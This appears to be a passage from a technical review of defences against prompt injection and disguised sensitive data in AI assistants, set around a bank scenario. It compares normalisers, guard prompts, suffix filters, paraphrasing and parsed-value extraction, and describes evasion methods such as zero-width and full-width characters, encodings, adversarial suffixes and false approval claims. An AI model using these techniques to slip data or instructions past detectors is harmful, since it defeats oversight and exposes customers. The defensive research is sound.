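| Original | ０２０ ７９[invisible]４６ ０９５８ | No |
| After step 1 | 020 79[invisible]46 0958 | No |
| After step 2 | 020 7946 0958 | Yes |

In Unicode, the code for each full-width digit is 65,248 higher than the code for the ordinary digit, and NFKC replaces the full-width digit with the ordinary one. Steps 3 and 4 change nothing here. In step 5, the rule matches the normalised text but not the original.

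The bank's program then has to mask the number in the original. The match covers 13 characters of the normalised text but 14 of the original, which includes the invisible character. If the program masked only the first 13, the final digit would stay visible, so it needs a record of where each normalised character came from. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* maps its findings back to the original message in this way.

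Sensitive data may be disguised by accident. Some keyboards produce full-width digits, and text copied from a web page can carry invisible characters. A difference between the original and normalised versions of a prompt is therefore a better reason to inspect it further than to block it.

### Two implementations that omit different steps

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a set of security controls for a personal AI assistant, intended for banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations. Its sanitiser handles text from chats, retrieved documents and tools before the text enters a prompt. In order, it

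- replaces control characters with a visible symbol;
- removes characters that change the direction of text;
- removes zero-width characters;
- puts a marker in front of lines that begin with a label such as "system" or "user";
- breaks up lines of three backticks, so that hostile text cannot close the code block in which the program has quoted it.

The sanitiser doesn't normalise characters or decode anything. It would leave Dana Holt's number unchanged if it were written in full-width digits, and it would not recognise a label written in look-alike letters.

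Its steps can also interfere with one another. Metere writes that the first step replaces every control character except the tab. Line breaks are control characters too, but the program presumably spares them, because replacing them would turn the text into a single line and the later searches for suspicious lines would find almost nothing. The last step inserts a zero-width character, so an operator who cleaned the text again would undo it.

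enclawed passes all 356 of its tests, including 95 simulated attacks. These tests check that the software behaves as designed. Metere gives no miss rate or false positive rate for the sanitiser, and does not claim that it stops prompt injection completely.

enclawed also has a pattern-based DLP scanner, which Metere calls a backstop because it cannot detect sensitive content that someone has paraphrased. By default, the scanner accepts about a million characters at most. A developer can set it to check only the beginning of a longer text, but then a long enough prefix would push a record out of its reach. Rejecting the text is safer.

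*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a filter for the text that an AI assistant reads from a shared screen. The filter unifies full-width and look-alike characters and recognises numbers whose digits have spaces between them. It lacks enclawed's rule for direction-changing characters, and neither system has decoders.

The researchers first tested PerceptFence on only three disguised examples, all written by hand, and it handled all three. Because they had written both the examples and the rules, they treat this result as a check for consistency, not as evidence of robustness. They then generated 9,600 cases, using 11 kinds of disguise to hide credentials, US social security numbers, card numbers, email addresses and injected instructions. The table shows the share of items removed from the 2,400 cases on which they also ran Microsoft's Presidio.

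| Disguise | PerceptFence | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction inside other wording | 91.7% | 0% |
| Split digits | 82.8% | 18.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 65.0% | 21.2% |
| Full-width and similar forms | 58.8% | 23.5% |
| Look-alike and zero-width characters together | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Zero-width characters | 52.6% | 39.1% |
| ROT13 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Hexadecimal | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Direction-changing characters | 8.7% | 26.3% |
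| Base64 | 0% | 17.6% |
| Digits and symbols in place of letters | 0% | 20.0% |
| All cases | 39.8% | 26.0% |

The first row is closest to a template because the researchers left the instruction intact and only put other words around it. PerceptFence's patterns still matched in most cases, as expected of fixed rules. Presidio scored zero there because it detects personal data, not instructions, which also makes the overall figures a poor comparison. Both tools probably caught some ROT13 items because ROT13 leaves digits unchanged.

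The 52.6% for zero-width characters is surprisingly low, since removing those characters should restore the item. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, reversed such insertions and recovered 97% of documents exactly. PerceptFence's patterns may have missed some items even without the disguise. Adding new patterns later raised the rate to 61.2%, which supports this explanation. Negi and Beshane give no rate for the same items in plain form, so it is unclear how many misses were due to the disguise.

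In a third test, a program converted images of 480 synthetic screens to text, and PerceptFence with the new patterns removed 91.8% of the 968 sensitive items that were still readable, compared with 58.1% for Presidio. The conversion turned the hyphens around the headings of some private keys into long dashes, and PerceptFence missed all nine of those keys. NFKC does not change long dashes back to hyphens, so the operator needs a separate rule for them. PerceptFence also removed useful text. On types of screen that the researchers had not used to write the patterns, it kept only 76.3% of the terms an engineer would need.

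### A guard prompt compared with a normaliser

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested both approaches on the same inputs. Their system uses a language model to analyse security logs, which contain text that attackers can write. They put a proxy in front of the model, built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The proxy uses a language model to check whether the log contains an injection, with a prompt that flags encoded content as suspicious.

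The researchers used 200 log entries with harmful requests and 1,000 harmless log lines. The model alone flagged 25.0% of the harmful entries. With the proxy, recall rose to 94.5%, and the false positive rate rose from zero to 0.1%.

The input check does not normalise anything, so this result does not show that normalisation works, even though the harmful entries included some with look-alike characters, Base64, zero-width characters or a fake system label. Koutidis and colleagues tested normalisation separately, with a small filter that reverses those four disguises without calling a language model. Their results for each category give the following counts.

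| Check | Caught, out of 150 plain entries | Caught, out of 50 disguised entries |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37 | 13 |
| Proxy's input check | 140 | 49 |
| Input check and normalising filter | 140 | 50 |

The model alone caught about a quarter of each group, so the disguises were not the main reason for its misses. The guard prompt produced nearly all of the improvement, and normalisation helped catch one more entry, which brought recall to 95.0%.

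A normaliser could help a weaker guard more than that result suggests, because the filter caught all 50 disguised entries by itself. It also flagged none of the harmless lines, but those came from server logs, and the researchers had built the filter to reverse exactly these disguises. A filter that treats unusual characters as a warning would probably block some of a bank's harmless emails, because they contain foreign names and encoded attachments.

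The filter is still worth having because it added no noticeable delay. The proxy raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because each request that passes needs three model calls in a row, each far longer than the single short call made without the proxy.

### Normalising at inference and normalising the training data

A company that trains its own detector can normalise the training examples, the text it checks later, or both. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these options for a classifier that distinguishes AI-written from human text. They tested it on RAID, a benchmark that includes twelve kinds of altered text. The table gives the share of AI-written texts the classifier caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts.

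| Training examples | Test text left as it was | Test text normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Left as they were | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Normalising the test text helped in both rows, but normalising the training examples hurt because it left the classifier with no examples of three of the alterations to learn from. Those three change only characters or spacing, so the normalised examples were identical to the clean ones, and the researchers discarded them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, this left 1,223 distinct ones, a loss of 35.4%.

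The evidence is much stronger for normalising the test text than for leaving the training examples unnormalised. If the company always normalises text before checking it, whether the training examples are normalised makes a difference of only 2.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.7 points. The normalised training set was also smaller, which could explain some of the gap. Leaving the examples unnormalised would matter more if the normaliser failed to recognise a character, because the classifier would have seen some disguised text in training.

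Normalisation made detection much better for two kinds of alteration but made little difference to the other ten, which included paraphrasing. The classifier trained on normalised text caught 11.1% of texts with look-alike characters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. In the best configuration in the table, both rates were 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* found a similar recovery in other detectors. With zero-width characters inserted, one of them wrongly classed 98.5% of human texts as AI-written. Cleaning the text cut this to 1.0% without changing the detector or its threshold. The results of a test that omits cleaning may therefore depend more on how the text was prepared than on how well the detector works.

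Unusual characters split words into unfamiliar tokens for a personal-data detector much as they do for these classifiers, which do not look for sensitive data. Normalisation could probably recover some of the data in unusual formats that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed. But Mady and colleagues worked only with English. Their procedure strips accents and replaces some Cyrillic and Greek letters with Latin ones, which would garble a Russian customer's name. A bank with such customers should use the normalised text only for checking and keep the original in its records.

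### Unfamiliar encodings and plain claims

A normaliser can reverse only the disguises that its developers anticipated. In the comparison with Presidio, PerceptFence removed 63.5% of the items in disguises for which it had a full rule, and 15.4% of those in disguises that Negi and Beshane had said its rules did not cover. The 15.4% falls to 11.0% when instructions inside other wording, which PerceptFence's injection patterns caught, are excluded. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found the same weakness in a guard that decoded a model's output before searching it for a secret. There were no leaks in the encodings the guard was built for, but the secret leaked in 33.3% of attempts with other encodings.

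Adding decoders would narrow this gap, but the attacker can choose an encoding after the defender has finished the list. The bank could instead require a review whenever it finds a long string that it cannot read. This seems practical for an assistant that emails customers, who rarely need such strings, but much less practical for a coding agent, whose files are full of them.

The employee at Dana Holt's bank may be able to mislead the detector without disguising any text. A sentence that calls Holt's record invented, or says that a manager has approved the transfer, uses ordinary letters and imitates no system label, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. A detector that relies on context will still treat it as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) report in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that adding a filter for suspicious keywords lowered the average success of injected text from 17.3% to 13.2%,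 but false claims of authority still got through. To keep such a claim from the detector, the bank would have to remove the whole sentence or pass on only selected fields of the record.

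## Removing the surrounding text or passing on only parsed values

The bank could keep a false claim of approval from influencing the detector by cutting out the claim, paraphrasing the whole input, or extracting the data and passing only the data to the detector. Each method also removes or changes honest text.

### A filter for computed suffixes

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, describe a program that deletes computed suffixes before a prompt reaches the main model.

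1. A segmentation model splits the prompt into pieces of about a sentence each, even where punctuation is missing.
2. A small classifier labels each piece 1 if it looks like part of a computed suffix, and 0 otherwise.
3. Two rules correct likely mistakes. A single 1 between two 0s becomes 0, because a working suffix rarely has ordinary text on both sides. A piece that contains only the word "question" or "answer" also becomes 0.
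4. The program deletes every piece still labelled 1 and joins the rest. An operator can have it raise a warning instead.

For example, if the classifier labels six pieces 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the first rule changes the second label to 0, and the program deletes only the last two pieces.

The researchers trained the classifier on 419,429 suffixes attached to everyday instructions. They then attacked three models with new suffixes and counted an attack as successful if any of 20 suffixes made the model comply with a harmful request.

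| Model | Attack generator | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

Khachaturov and Mullins write in their abstract that the filter reduces the attack's success rate to below 4%, which does not match the GPT-3.5 result. In one failure, the filter deleted the nonsense in a suffix but left two ordinary words, and GPT-3.5 still complied. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute this to the model's weak safety training. But the filter also left those two words in the prompt because they looked like normal text, as every word of a fluent template would.

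They did not test fluent templates, and they acknowledge that the filter may miss handwritten attacks. A sentence about test data resembles the everyday instructions that the classifier learned to keep. Even if the classifier flagged such a sentence, the first correction rule would restore it when it stood alone between two harmless pieces.

The filter takes little computing power. Its two models total about 387 million parameters and need 1.7 GB of graphics memory, and it adds no computation to the main model. Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by −5.1% to +0.8%. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute most of these changes to chance, but both models they ran on two common-sense tests lost 3–5% on each test, so the filter probably deleted some useful text. It might delete more from bank records, whose codes and account numbers look less like everyday instructions.

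In 2.9% of the attacked prompts, the filter deleted everything, including the request. This is safe if the main model receives only the filtered text. But if the bank filtered only the detector's copy, the detector would receive an empty prompt and flag nothing, while the main model would receive the whole record. Paraphrasing and extraction carry the same risk.

### Filters for fluent commands and claims

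Fluent injected text is harder to remove because its form does not reveal it. *PISanitizer* (2025) notes, for long documents, that a filter has to understand a passage's purpose. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which removes suspicious sentences one by one, also assumes that the defender does not know where the added text is.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model that takes the user's request and the retrieved text and outputs the text without the injected commands. It needs the request to distinguish injected commands from those that belong in the text. For example, an email listing the week's tasks consists mostly of commands, and deleting them all would leave little to summarise.

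The filter reduced the average success rate of attacks on three benchmarks from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced usefulness by about 1%. Wang and colleagues had kept the wordings of some of these attacks out of training, so the filter had learned more than a list of phrases. They did not test computed strings, so their results complement those for suffix filtering.

All the attacks they describe contain a command, and the method depends on this because it looks for imperative sentences. A heading stating that Dana Holt's record is invented contains no command, so the filter would probably keep it. The filter also treats the user's request as trusted, so an employee could put the false claim there.

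One of the text-cleaning rules in *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for AI agents, applies to any statement that a payee's account has changed. It replaces the statement and the new account with a neutral placeholder. A bank could write similar rules for claims of approval, but it would have to anticipate the wording. Such rules also remove true claims. This may do little harm in payments, since a careful business confirms a new account by another route. Removing every mention of approval from an employee's request would do more harm if the bank had no other record of who approved what.

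### Paraphrasing the input

With paraphrasing, nobody has to locate the added text. Another model rewrites everything, in the hope that a hidden command loses its force.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested this on AI agents that run commands on a computer and read files containing an attacker's instructions. Before a file or a program's output reached an agent, the agent's own model rewrote the text as neutral information, under instructions to remove commands and keep code, file paths and numbers unchanged.

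The researchers compared defences on attacks and tasks to which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks on five models succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. Paraphrasing lowered this to 41.9%, but the success rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. If the average gives each model equal weight, the rate for the other three fell by about 30 points on average.

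Nguyen and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing can backfire, but the increases in attack success for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B may come from incomplete coverage. For four of the five models, including these two, they tested paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks. The undefended runs for these two models apparently covered all ten. In the full benchmark, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time on those seven tasks and 22% on the other three. The difference in coverage could therefore make paraphrasing look about six points worse than it was, which is more than either increase. This estimate is rough because the full benchmark includes more models and attacks.

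Paraphrasing looks like a weak defence. Telling the agent to follow only its original task, and repeating this after everything the agent read, lowered attack success to 14.3% on average. Shi and colleagues likewise found that, on Gemini, a warning after the retrieved text worked far better than paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing seems even less suited to false claims about data. A rewriter that removes commands and keeps information would probably keep the statement that a record is invented, and might reword an awkward excuse as a confident claim. It could also change the record itself. Instructions to preserve numbers protect the account number, but the note about Dana Holt's loan and divorce is prose, so the rewriter might drop the detail that makes it sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues tested neither problem, because their attacks were commands, such as to copy a password file.

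### Passing on only parsed values

Extraction changes the default. The bank names the fields that a check may read, and a program discards everything else.

In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested this on five small models that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Each model applied six policies, including one against sending data outside the company. The attacker added a false note to a field that the model read, such as a claim that an outside address was an approved copy of an internal one.

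When the models read the field as written, the note reversed 53% of correct decisions to block, on average across the six policies. The attack's success rate fell to zero for every model and policy when a program first parsed the field and passed on only its value, such as the bare address.

The design should produce a rate of zero because the note no longer reached the model. The result confirms that the parser removed the note, but does not show whether the models could resist a false note they had read.

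The attacker can also choose a misleading value, such as an outside address that contains the company's own name. The parser correctly passes this address on because it is the real one. The table gives the average success of both attacks.

| Check | False note, field as written | False note, parsed value | Misleading value, field as written | Misleading value, parsed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
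| LAYA-EN | 61.2% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LAYA-ML | 20.1% | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| LAYA-TD | 66.2% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| RLCD | 60.7% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VON | 49.1% | 0% | 16.7% | 20.3% |
| Coded rule | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 0% |

Parsing helped two of the models against misleading values and made little or no difference to the other three. It also hardly changed the mistakes the models made when there was no attack. They still allowed between 3.7% and 34.0% of forbidden actions with parsed values.

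The coded rule made no errors on any of the six policies. Azizi and colleagues argue that if a program can parse the input well enough to protect the model, it can also make the decision without the model. This holds for their test, where they generated every action from a few known facts and put each fact in its own field. It would also hold for a bank rule against sending messages that contain an account number to outside addresses.

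The argument does not apply to Dana Holt's loan note, because a program can copy the note but cannot reduce it to a value that shows whether it is sensitive. If the bank passes the whole note to the detector, the employee can write the false claim inside it, so extraction gives no protection. If the bank leaves the note out, the detector cannot judge it.

The bank can still keep the note from leaving by giving the main model only the parsed fields too. An assistant that arranges appointments, for example, may need a customer's name and a date but not her loan history. This protects the note without the bank having to classify it, but it would not work for an employee who needs a summary of the whole file.

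### A test record without its label

Suppose an employee on the bank's software team pastes a record for an invented customer, Lena Moss, into the assistant and asks whether it fits on one screen. The heading correctly labels the record as synthetic, but the detector receives only the values the parser extracts, without the heading.

| Part of the prompt | Parser's action | What the detector receives |
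|---|---|---|
| Heading: "Synthetic record for the June test" | Discards it | Nothing |
| Name: Lena Moss | Copies it | Lena Moss |
| Born: 4 March 1988 | Converts it to a standard date | 1988-03-04 |
| Account: 4071 8823 | Removes the space | 40718823 |
| Note: missed two payments in spring | Leaves it out | Nothing |
| Question about the screen | Discards it | Nothing |

The detector receives a name, a date of birth and an account number, and blocks the prompt. It would also block Dana Holt's record under a false heading with the same words, because it receives the same kinds of values in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently. The bank has stopped the false label from working, but the true label is now ignored too, which causes the same kind of false positive as when PolicyGuard blocks labelled test keys.

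The bank can recover some of the lost information by having a program look up the parsed account number in its customer database. If no customer has that number, that supports the claim that the record is synthetic. A missing number is weaker evidence if someone might have mistyped or altered it.

Removing the surrounding text can also make a detector miss sensitive data, because OpenAI's Privacy Filter found much more of it when an accurate description came first. The bank could miss less by having its own program put a field name, such as "account number", before each value. This works best when the program identifies the field by its format or its position in a form, because an employee who can choose the field names can still mislead the detector.

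Keeping the context helps only if the detector can use it. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* tests a small model on pairs that place the same sentence in two different contexts. Before training, the model judged the sentence correctly in both contexts in only 11.7% of pairs, far fewer than a classifier that ignored the context.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the context

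The bank could keep the benefits of context by running the detector twice, once on the whole prompt and once on the extracted data, and having a person review any prompt where the two results differ.

| Data alone | Data with context | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | Dana Holt's record with an ordinary request | Block |
| Block | Allow | Any record under a heading that calls it synthetic | Person decides |
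| Allow | Block | Sales figures under a heading that calls them confidential | Person decides |
| Allow | Allow | A question about opening hours | Allow |

No published study appears to have tested this arrangement on sensitive data, so its value is inferred from how the parts behave. Its main advantage is that it limits what added text can achieve. A record passes automatically only if both runs allow it, and the employee's wording cannot affect the run that never sees it. If the extraction is clean and the reviewers decide correctly, no template can raise the miss rate above the detector's miss rate on the data alone.

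How much protection this gives depends on the data. Pattern rules miss few account numbers in a standard format, so the limit would be low for those. OpenAI's figure for values without a description implies a limit of about 42% for Privacy Filter, which is too high to rely on. The limit does not help with the loan note unless the extraction can separate the note from any claim inside it.

The nearest published comparison is in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, which examines a detector of injected instructions. Many of the test texts appeared both alone and inside a fixed wrapper that imitated a call to a software tool. The detector flagged 21.2% of 747 harmless texts when they stood alone and 3.2% when they were wrapped. Wrapping removed 139 flags and added five, so the verdict changed for 144 texts, or 19%. The share of malicious texts flagged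 rose from 86.0% to 98.0%, so at least 12% of those verdicts changed too.

A paired check would have sent all of these to a person. The rate for a bank could be much lower, because this test set was unusual in that the choice of wrapper alone revealed whether a text was malicious. The comparison still shows that differences in context can produce many disagreements even when no one is trying to deceive the detector.

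The same system already referred uncertain cases to people. Without a second model to review those cases, it referred 68.5% of the 5,000 test texts, most of which were attacks. It referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, if a bank received 10,000 harmless prompts a day, people would have to review about 1,000 of them.

Some disagreements would be noise. If a data detector's verdicts varied between identical runs as much as Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, noise would add about 30 to 320 cases a day at the same bank. Repeating only the checks that disagreed would remove many of these with little extra computation, and a database lookup could settle some of the rest before a person saw them.

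The added text may also mislead the person who reviews the remaining cases. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had two people check 80 harmful replies that had fooled a model after harmless text was added around them. In two of the 80, a refusal placed before the reply also misled one of the checkers. A reviewer at the bank would therefore need the customer database and the approval log as well as the employee's explanation.
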